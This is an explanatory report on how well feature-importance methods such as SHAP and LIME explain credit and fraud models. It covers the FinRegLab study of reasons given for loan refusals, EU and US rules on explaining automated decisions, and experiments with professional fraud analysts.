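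$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 50% for both, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A model with income as its only feature shows how this can happen. Income's SHAP score is then the prediction minus the average prediction. Two such models could both predict a 50% risk for an applicant with an income of £30,000, even though the risk just above that income falls in one model and rises in the other. The models could also differ at much higher incomes, so that both average 30% over all borrowers. Both would then give income a score of +20 percentage points. Because the average includes borrowers who are nothing like the applicant, the score can be the same whatever the model predicts at incomes close to the applicant's.

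The theorem therefore means that the scores alone cannot reliably show which direction to change a feature in, or whether the model would react to a change at all. A model can use a feature whose score is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect, an inference that the scores cannot support in general.

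This result is about guarantees, so scores might still be informative for the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on neural networks using five standard tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval. They compared what the scores implied about each numerical feature with what happened when they changed it. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. LIME, which looks only at similar cases, did much better on tabular data, but only sometimes. The experiments did not include the tree models that AutoML platforms often select, so SHAP might do better on those.

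They propose running the model many times with the feature changed. For ten features together, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where a small change matters, without false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. A lender interested in one column needs far fewer runs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary scores fail even for very simple functions if the features contain one correlated group, but that scores for whole groups of features can succeed. A lender might then report one score for income and debts together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accept that every method relies on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them, which would help a model reviewer more than a loan officer.

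### When methods disagree

Trying a second explanation method may not resolve an analyst's doubts about the first, because the two can conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results conflict. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

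Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on a table of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features and a table of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some individuals, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, perhaps because it has more features. Four of the six methods rely on a model's gradients, which tree models don't have, so a lender with a tree model would get fewer conflicting answers. The research organisation FinRegLab found that commercial explanation tools can also disagree when applied to credit data.

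In a further study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners who work with machine learning saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A fraud analyst or seller would have even less basis for choosing.

Two methods can give different importance scores without either containing a mistake. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which one is correct is usually the wrong question, since the methods calculate different things. Even "SHAP" can refer to two calculations. If a model uses only the payroll column and ignores the identical income figure from the application form, one version assigns all the importance to the payroll column because it measures which columns the model uses. The other version measures which columns carry the information. It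 fills in unknown columns with values that fit the known ones, and since either income column reveals the other, it splits the importance equally between them. A lender that wants to know whether a prohibited column influences its decisions would need to know which version it has.

How someone prepares the data can also change the explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) grouped ages into bins while holding the classifier fixed. At most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, but for 45% to 94% of the people, depending on the settings, age's SHAP score changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's when Patel repeated the calculation. The rankings hardly moved, however, and the top three features stayed the same. A decision-maker would have noticed little from the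 order of the features alone, but might have drawn a different conclusion from the size of their scores.

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that they are right, because two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* points out. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This spares users a confusing choice, but the agreement no longer provides independent support for either explanation.

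### Finding leaked information

Importance scores are much more useful for finding leakage, the error Qlik illustrates with a sale's closing date. Suppose Sam's table includes the minutes of repair work on each product. The factory records repair time only after an inspector rejects a product, so every product that passes has a zero. The model is almost perfect in tests on past data, with an AUC of 0.99. But in production it would have to predict before the inspection, when the column is still empty.

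On the Feature Impact chart, repair time would be at 100% and everything else close to zero. To recognise the problem, Sam only needs to know when the factory fills in the column, not what causes defects or how the platform calculated the bar. She is more likely to know that than an outside data scientist. She can then remove the column and retrain the model. If the AUC drops to 0.74, that is a more realistic estimate of how well the model will do, and the new chart shows what it relies on without the leak.

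This works because Sam uses the score only to choose which columns to check, then uses the factory's own records to determine whether each one is legitimate. Some columns with tall bars will turn out to be harmless, since good predictors also rank high.

A short bar doesn't rule out a leak. If the table also contains a repair code, the cost of parts and the technician's hours, the leaked information is spread over four columns. Shuffling one leaves the other three intact, so each may have a short bar, and removing any one of them would barely reduce accuracy. DataRobot's permutation version of Feature Impact can at least flag redundant columns. A derived feature can also hide a leak. If a platform combined repair time with the work shift and split the credit evenly, as Driverless AI does by default, the shift would get half the credit. To find leaks like these, Sam would have to check when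 the factory records each column, including those near the bottom of the chart.

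## FinRegLab's test of commercial explanation tools on loan refusals

American lenders must give refused applicants written reasons, so importance scores can become the official explanation of a decision. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested how well commercial tools identify those reasons. They did the study for FinRegLab, a nonprofit whose funders for the project included JPMorgan Chase. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools in consumer lending.

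### The duty to give reasons

The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act both require lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. The duty also covers some less favourable offers, such as a higher interest rate based on a credit report. The usual maximum is four reasons, or five if the number of credit inquiries is a key factor. The lender doesn't have to describe its decision rules or say whether a figure was too high or too low. The regulations' sample reasons include "length of employment".

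Lenders also have some freedom in how they work out the reasons. They can compare the applicant with people who barely qualified or with the average applicant. Suppose an applicant has used 60% of their credit limit, while the average applicant has used 55% and people who barely qualified have used 30%. The debt is a minor reason in the comparison with the average applicant but could be the main one in the other comparison. The applicant can't tell from the letter which comparison the lender made.

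In 2022 the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, addressed complicated models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender could not excuse a failure to comply by saying that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB also reminded lenders to validate any method that only approximates a model but, as Blattner and colleagues point out, did not specify how.

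The CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents on May 12, 2025, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists several items on AI-based refusals among them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. Lenders must still give reasons for refusals, because that duty comes from the two laws and their regulations, but they no longer have the regulator's official view of how it applies to models that nobody can read directly.

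### 3,000 refusals with four reasons each

Seven companies took part in FinRegLab's wider project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Blattner and colleagues anonymized the companies' results, so a lender can't use the study to choose a supplier or find out how H2O.ai's tools performed.

The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The data included their debts, credit limits, late payments and credit inquiries. The models predicted whether a person would have serious trouble with any credit card, or go bankrupt, within two years of opening the new account. About 15% of the borrowers with known outcomes had such trouble.

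The researchers built four models, two with a short list of features and two with everything available:

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Simple neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Complex neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The complex models were more accurate, so a lender might want one even though it is hard to explain. Four of the companies also contributed their own models. One had 1,306 features, and software had generated 962 of them automatically.

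The researchers counted an applicant as refused if the predicted risk was above 10%. Applicants below that threshold had an average predicted risk of about 3%. The researchers randomly selected 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model refused. They used the same 3,000 for every model, although some of the other models would have approved a few of them.

Six companies worked on these refusals. Five supplied four reasons for each applicant, to match the usual length of a letter, while the sixth only looked for ways to win approval. The researchers added four versions of their own, made with open-source software. The nine tools chose their reasons in three ways:

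| Method of choosing four features | Company tools | Open-source tools |
|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 3 | 1 |
| Largest SHAP values, ignoring plus and minus signs | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 1 | 2 |

A tool that ignores the signs of SHAP values can list an applicant's strength as a reason for refusal. Suppose an applicant's SHAP values are +6 points for late payments, +5 for card balances, +4 for a short credit history, +3 for credit inquiries and −7 for a small mortgage. The tool would list the mortgage first, even though it lowered the predicted risk. Since the letter doesn't have to say whether a figure was too high or too low, the applicant might read "mortgage balance" and conclude that the mortgage was too large.

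### Neighbours who share the reasons

Nobody knows the correct four reasons for a real refusal, so the researchers tested the tools' answers indirectly. For each refused applicant, they found the nearest neighbour, the other applicant with the most similar values on the four features the tool had named. If those features set refused applicants apart, the model should refuse the neighbour too. The researchers also matched applicants on four features chosen at random, to set a minimum standard for the tools to beat.

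The table gives the share of neighbours the model would have approved, so lower figures are better. Each range runs from the best tool to the worst.

| Source of the four features | Complex models: average | Range | Logistic regression: average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 3–6% | 9% | 3–17% |
| All SHAP tools | 9% | 3–24% | 8% | 3–17% |
| LIME | 28% | 20–42% | 18% | 16–21% |
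| Random choice | 33% | | 27% | |

On the complex models, the tools that picked the largest positive SHAP values were clearly the best. The 24% result came from a tool that ignored whether the values were positive or negative. The worst LIME tool, at 42%, did worse than picking features at random. A lender using that tool would still have had a letter with four specific reasons, and a reader could not have detected the problem from the letter.

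The choice of tool mattered less for logistic regression, where every tool beat the random choice. The researchers also found that commercial tools were not noticeably better or worse than open-source ones. In this study, the method of ranking mattered more than the supplier, though a paid tool may come with better support or a better interface.

A low percentage shows that the four features identify the kind of applicant the model refuses, but not that those features by themselves produced the refusal. Two applicants with the same history of late card payments probably resemble each other in dozens of other columns, because so much of a credit report is correlated.

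### Changing the four features

The researchers' other test addressed that question more directly. They changed the four named features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and ran the model again. If those features drove the refusal, the predicted risk should fall more than it does when four random features are changed in the same way.

| Source of the four features | Complex models: average change in risk | Newly approved | Logistic regression: average change in risk | Newly approved |
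|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | −4 points | 13% | −7 points | 9% |
| All SHAP tools | −3 points | 11% | −5 points | 8% |
| LIME | +1 point | 3% | −12 points | 16% |
| Random choice | 0 | 2% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, the positive-SHAP tools always beat the random choice, while LIME beat it in only 56% of comparisons and on average moved the risk in the wrong direction. On logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP. The researchers suggest that LIME's linear approximation may suit a model that is close to linear. So a lender that found LIME worked well on its old scoring model could not assume that its refusal letters would still be accurate after it moved to XGBoost.

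The main version of the test sometimes moved a feature in an unfavourable direction in order to change as many features as possible, which may have made the results less clear. A stricter version, which left such features unchanged, produced similar results overall.

The researchers also replaced each named feature with the one most closely correlated with it and made the same changes. On the complex models, the features with the largest positive SHAP values always lowered the risk by more than their substitutes did. The tools had therefore identified the right area of the credit report and, within it, columns that mattered more to the model than related ones. LIME's features lowered the risk by more than their substitutes 56% of the time.

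But even the best tool's changes won approval for only 15% of the applicants. Correlation between features explains much of the apparent conflict with the previous test, in which the model refused about 96% of the neighbours who shared the same four features. A complex model might have separate columns for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. A neighbour who matches the applicant on one of these will usually be similar on the other two, so the model refuses them too. If the researchers improve only one column, the other two still record the late payments and the predicted risk hardly falls. Some of the 3,000 applicants also had predicted risks so far above 10% that changing any four features was unlikely to be enough.

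When the companies explained their own models, changing the four features lowered the risk by 6 to 10 points, and 11% to 38% of the applicants won approval. The order of the reasons was less reliable. For three of the five company models in this test, the first two reasons had a larger effect than the last two only about half the time, so an applicant would have gained little by concentrating on the top of the list. Derived features make a model harder to audit, even for specialists with full access to the data. The researchers couldn't run the correlation check on one company's model because they couldn't find features closely related to its newly engineered ones.

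### How often the tools agreed

For every pair of tools, the researchers counted how many of the four features named by each tool matched when both explained the same refusal by the same model. They then sorted the features into groups and counted again, treating two different features as a match if they belonged to the same group. The second count is closer to what lenders do when they turn hundreds of features into a few standard phrases.

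One scheme had 14 groups based on what the feature described, such as loan balance, credit limit or severe delinquency. Another had only four, based on the type of product: mortgages, home-equity credit lines, credit cards, and features not tied to any one product. Combining the two schemes gave 56 groups. For the complex models, the average number of matches out of four was:

| Pairs of tools | Exact feature | 56 groups | 14 groups | 4 groups |
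|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 1.79 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |
| All nine tools | 0.74 | 1.31 | 1.50 | 3.51 |

Blattner and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between the good tools disappears once related features count as the same. Their figures support this only for the coarsest grouping. The good tools disagreed on about 2.2 reasons out of four. Sorting the features into 14 groups removed about a fifth of that disagreement, and sorting them into four removed about three fifths. But with only four groups, nearly any two tools will seem to agree. Average agreement was even higher across all pairs, including the poor tools, than among the good ones. Two refusal letters could both list "credit cards" as a reason when one tool had identified unpaid balances and the other a recent fall in the credit limit, and the applicant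 would need to respond to these differently.

The correlations are better support for the researchers' conclusion. The features named by two positive-SHAP tools had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs of features and 0.13 for LIME. When these SHAP tools named different features, the features tended to be related.

Agreement was higher for logistic regression, where two positive-SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 features before grouping and 2.7 after the features were sorted into 14 groups. It was lower when the researchers kept the same tool but changed the model. The reasons for a refusal by XGBoost and by the complex neural network overlapped by only 30%, or slightly more than one feature in four. The two models may well rely on different columns, so the low overlap isn't necessarily a fault. But an applicant refused by two lenders using the same credit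 report could get two accurate letters that give mostly different reasons.

### Advice on how to win approval

The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. American law doesn't require lenders to give such advice, but many people would probably look for it in a refusal letter. The researchers asked for about four changes per applicant, but this wasn't a strict limit. They also told the companies which features can change within 12 months and how much those features normally change.

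Some companies took the features with the highest SHAP values and tried different changes until one worked. Others used search algorithms, and one looked for a group of approved applicants whose situation seemed within the refused person's reach. The results were averages over four or five tools:

| Model | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes larger than any seen in the data |
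|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool suggested changes that would lead to approval for 98% of the applicants XGBoost had refused, but it averaged 235 changes per applicant, too many for anyone to follow. The tool with the lowest success rate suggested four changes per applicant, and 7% of its applicants were approved.

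The companies did better with some of their own models. With one model, three changes were enough for 31% of the applicants, and only 1% of those changes went beyond what people in the data had managed within a year. With another, four changes were enough for 67%, but about two thirds of the changes exceeded that limit. The first result is probably more useful, since those applicants could have made the proposed changes.

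All these figures are calculated as if each feature could change independently. An applicant who pays off a credit card with a personal loan improves one feature and worsens another, so the model's new prediction would overstate the benefit. Paying off a card with savings might improve several features at once, and the benefit would then be larger than predicted.

The reasons for refusal were often a poor guide to what an applicant should change. For about a third of applicants, a company's advice included none of the four features it had named as reasons. The advice also varied widely between companies. Depending on the model, two companies' routes to approval had no feature in common for 62% to 88% of applicants. Cheon and colleagues found a similar gap between reasons and remedies in their home-equity data, although they looked for changes to a single feature. A loan officer who presents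 the reasons to a refused customer as things to work on would often be giving bad advice.

### From features to a letter

No applicant received a letter based on these results. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features from the companies, which saw only basic information about those features, such as whether a column held a ratio or a balance. The companies therefore could not use their knowledge of lending to reject an implausible reason or translate the features into the standard phrases that lenders send to applicants. Most of the companies don't offer that translation, so lenders usually have to do it themselves.

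The translation could make an explanation easier to understand, since "change in average retail card balance over 24 months" would mean little to most people, while "high card balances" is clear and covers several related columns. It could also make the explanation less accurate, because a lender that has to fit the effects of 652 features into four phrases will lose a good deal of information. The study doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost, or whether a loan officer could tell if a phrase fitted the case.

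The models were also simpler to build than those a bank would use, and the researchers did not put them through the repeated reviews that lenders normally carry out. Because there were no known correct answers, a tool could get a good result by beating random features, which is a low standard for a letter explaining why someone was refused a credit card.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a shorter overview for policymakers, concludes that lenders should choose the right tool for each model and task, and interpret its output with an understanding of the underlying data. This is reasonable advice for a lender's modelling team, who can repeat the neighbour test on their own refusals. A loan officer can't follow it, because the good tools differed from the bad ones in their ranking method, and neither the officer nor the applicant can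 see which method produced the four reasons.

### The EU ruling on credit scores

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a broader right. Someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means for a credit score.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that cost €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score, which suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found the explanation inadequate, and another court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose.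 The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on February 27, 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated. The court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

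That suggestion resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which importance scores can't replace. But the judges offered it only as an example and did not consider importance scores, so a well-written list of reasons might still be acceptable. FinRegLab's results suggest that counterfactual explanations can be awkward too, because for many applicants refused by a complex model, an honest explanation would be that no small set of realistic changes would have altered the result.

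The agency's first answer, which referred to "equal weighting", was easy to understand but useless, because it didn't explain how a customer with an apparently excellent score had failed to qualify for a €10 contract. The ruling requires the agency to explain how it reached the result of the real assessment, including any difference from the score it disclosed. If the agency believes that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer can see. Under the ruling, Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied the customer access to trade secrets.

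The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, from 2023, that widened this category. Under that ruling, a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it when deciding whether to accept the customer. A lender whose officers sign off each case but almost always follow the score would therefore have difficulty arguing that the officers made the decision.

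### The AI Act's right to explanation

Under Article 86 of the more recent *EU AI Act*, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The organisation must have based the decision on the system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

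Refused applicants appear to have had this right to an explanation since August 2, 2026, though this is less certain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the act and postponed its main rules for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, does not list Article 86, which grants the right, among the postponed parts.

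A lender could argue, however, that no credit model may officially count as high-risk until December 2027, because the postponed parts include most of Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk. A refused applicant could reply that the legislators did not postpone Article 86 and that the act's annex already names credit assessment. Until a court or the European Commission settles the matter, a lender that waits for 2027 is taking a legal risk.

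Article 86 requires an explanation of the part the system played in the whole decision, which neither SHAP nor LIME calculates. If a loan officer looked at a risk of 50%, checked two payslips and then refused the application, the lender would have to explain what the 50% contributed. To do that, it would need to know how the officer had used the number and the reasons listed with it. The 2026 amendments also changed the duty to educate such staff. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), organisations must take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but the new text does not require anyone to reach a particular level.

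## Two experiments with professional fraud analysts

Two experiments on card fraud tested explanations on professional fraud analysts, whereas FinRegLab's researchers tested them by running models. The analysts judged real payments, sometimes with only a model's score and sometimes with a list of reasons as well, and the experimenters compared their decisions with records of which payments were fraudulent. Both experiments involved the same online retailer and the same three analysts. The 2021 experiment suggested that a score makes analysts less accurate and that explanations may restore some of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, the score helped, and the explanations mostly slowed the analysts down.

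### Payments the model is unsure about

The retailer's model, a random forest, gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 (about 82%) and rejects those above 617 (about 3%). Analysts review the payments in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flag. They can see the addresses, the items ordered, the buyer's device and location, and the card's history. They then approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

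Explanations can't easily help analysts here, because every score in the review band is close to the middle of the range. Even a perfectly faithful list of reasons would mostly explain why a score is neither high nor low.

The explanations showed six of the more than 100 features, those with the largest importance scores. Features that pushed the score towards fraud were red, and those that pushed it away were green. The researchers tried three methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for tree models) and TreeInterpreter, which follows a case down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction at the branches that use it.

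### The 2021 experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts information in stages. The analysts judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the score, then 300 with each type of explanation. They could only approve or decline each payment. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, which means random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

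| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 45 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 46 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50 s |

With the score, the analysts worked a quarter faster, but their accuracy fell to little better than a coin toss. Both changes were statistically significant at the researchers' threshold, which accepts a 10% risk of mistaking chance for a real effect (5% is more common). Adding explanations recovered between half and four fifths of the lost accuracy. None of these gains over the score alone was significant, although the team that ran the 2022 experiment later described them as if they were.

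The three methods gave the analysts quite different explanations. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, and the most common one appeared in 90% of them. TreeInterpreter used 107. For the same payment, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their reasons on average. The analysts rated LIME less helpful than the other two methods for deciding quickly, probably because its explanations varied so little.

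### Counting money instead of mistakes

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, argue that the earlier set-up differed too much from the analysts' real work. They used the real fraud rate for reviewed payments, 15%, let the analysts escalate, and raised the number of payments to 500 in each condition. They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features picked at random from the model. The other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address, and coloured them red or green at random.

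Their main measure was the money the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would earn:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{\sum_{\text{wrongly declined}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{\text{missed fraud}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of payment *i*. A satisfied customer's future purchases are worth λ = 3 times the current one. If the analyst wrongly declines a payment, the customer abandons the purchase with probability β = 0.5 and leaves the retailer for good with probability δ = 0.1. Missing a fraud costs α = 3 times the payment, which covers the goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. For a payment of $100, approving a legitimate customer is therefore worth $400, wrongly declining one costs $80, and missing a fraud costs $300. An escalated payment counts as correct but adds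 ten minutes to the decision time.

| What the analysts saw | Money lost | Time per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random reasons | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
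| With irrelevant reasons | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

None of the differences in money lost was statistically significant, even when the researchers varied the assumed costs, for example by setting the cost of a missed fraud at one to six times the payment.

The score did make analysts significantly faster and more accurate, and it reduced escalations from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%. Accuracy improved almost entirely because analysts declined fewer legitimate customers. They caught no more fraud than before, and since missed fraud is the more expensive mistake, the retailer saved little.

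Adding real explanations to the score did not significantly change accuracy or losses. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down, by about 15 seconds per payment. LIME added six seconds, which could have been due to chance.

The times depend heavily on the ten minutes added for each escalation. Without those ten minutes, the averages would be about 44 seconds with data only, 38 with the score and between 42 and 49 with the real explanations. So the score saved the analysts only about six seconds per payment, and most of its benefit came from sending fewer payments to their senior colleagues. With TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, the analysts spent slightly longer on a payment than with data only.

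### More confident, but no better

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating to 12% of decisions with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases over the score alone were significant for TreeInterpreter and LIME. LIME, which had the highest share of top ratings, also had the largest losses. Analysts rated the available information as high quality more often with explanations than without, but they escalated about as many payments.

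*In Search of Verifiability* cites several other experiments in which explanations raised people's confidence or made the AI seem more useful. A company that tested LIME by surveying these analysts would probably have concluded that it was a success.

The analysts could tell the real explanations from the fake ones. When the reasons were random or irrelevant, their confidence fell back to about the level it had reached with the score alone, and they rated the information much lower. But their losses were no greater than with the real explanations, which gave them no measurable benefit.

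Interviews after the experiment suggest why. One analyst ignored explanations that didn't make sense and so worked faster. Another double-checked them against the transaction data, which took time. An analyst also said the explanations could help point to parts of the data that deserved a closer look. The analysts wanted to check the reasons easily, see how reliable past explanations had been, and have the important facts in one window. Instead, the six features appeared as an extra item on an already long screen.

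### How the design could reverse the conclusion

The fraud rate and the choice of measure can change the ranking of the conditions even if the analysts behave identically. The following table applies the 2021 error rates to a batch with 15% fraud, using the 2022 costs. It assumes fraudulent and legitimate payments have the same average value.

| What the analysts saw in 2021 | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Money lost, 15% fraud |
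|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |

The data-only condition drops from first place to fourth on accuracy, and LIME moves into first, because analysts with explanations declined fewer legitimate payments. This matters much more when 85% of payments are legitimate. Financially, data only, TreeSHAP and LIME are practically equal. A 2021 headline such as "analysts decide best without the model" would therefore hold only for an artificial batch of payments.

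Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time but would lose the retailer about 13%. The real analysts were less accurate than that in every condition of the 2022 experiment. The same problem appeared on a smaller scale in the LIME condition, which had both the highest accuracy and the highest losses.

Recalculation doesn't explain everything, because the score alone still comes last. With the score, the same analysts caught 25% of the fraud in 2021 and 49% in 2022, a gap that sampling error is unlikely to explain. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate confused the analysts, who were used to seeing far less fraud. The 2021 figures fit this idea. With the score, the analysts declined only about 22% of the payments, although half were fraudulent, so their accuracy could not have exceeded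 72% even if every decline had been correct. Practice and the option to escalate doubtful cases may also have helped in 2022.

The explanations' apparent benefit in 2021 was a recovery from an unusually poor result with the score. In 2022 the analysts did well with the score, so there was no lost accuracy to recover.

### What three analysts can and cannot settle

The 2022 experiment is the better guide to how explanations would work at this retailer. Its tasks, costs and fraud rate were realistic, and its three participants were the only analysts available for this work. But three people are too few to show how fraud analysts in general would respond. The researchers randomly assigned payments, rather than analysts, to conditions, and some analysts worked much faster than others. The main results for time and accuracy held in a statistical model that accounted for differences between analysts.

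The order of the conditions is a more serious problem. Every analyst worked first with data only, then with the score, then with TreeSHAP, and finally with fake explanations that gave random reasons, so the effects of practice or boredom can't be separated from the effect of the information. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with random reasons partly because TreeSHAP came earlier, and the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end. Practice could also explain their growing confidence, but then it should not have fallen when the fake explanations appeared.

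The experiment could also have missed a useful benefit. With 500 payments in each condition and accuracy at about 82%, an explanation would have to change accuracy by around six percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The measure of losses is even less precise because a few large payments can dominate it. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that TreeSHAP's true effect on losses could be anywhere from a reduction of about two percentage points to an increase of more than three. A two-point reduction would be useful, since total losses were only 8.9% with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues report statistical power only for decision times, where it was almost 70% for comparing explanations with the score.

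The experiment provides fairly good evidence against a large benefit from explanations, but it does not show that they have no effect on losses. The retailer would need a larger trial to justify the extra time.

### Computer models in place of the analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for a cheaper way to compare explanation methods. They replaced the analysts with random forests that used the same transaction data, scores and explanations to detect fraud. Each forest was trained on 1,000 payments and tested on another 500. If an explanation contains useful information about fraud that the data and score lack, the decisions of a model that receives it should lose less money.

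The losses were 9.7% without explanations, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME. The confidence intervals overlapped widely, so explanations did not significantly help these simulated users, just as they did not significantly help the real analysts. This is not very surprising, because an explanation is calculated from the payment's data and the fraud model, and the simulated users already had the data and the model's score.

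On individual payments, the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the original fraud score did. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures the information in an explanation, not how people use it. An explanation that contains no new information might still help a person if it draws attention to the right part of a long screen.

With only the score and six reasons, and no transaction data, losses hardly changed for TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%) and rose modestly for TreeSHAP (from 8.1% to 9.7%). For LIME they rose significantly, from 10.3% to 15.2%. A short screen based on TreeInterpreter might therefore save analysts time, which is close to what they asked for in the interviews. The study didn't test such a screen with real analysts, who might reasonably object to judging a payment they couldn't see in full.

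### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A good explanation should reduce both by helping people tell correct output from incorrect output.

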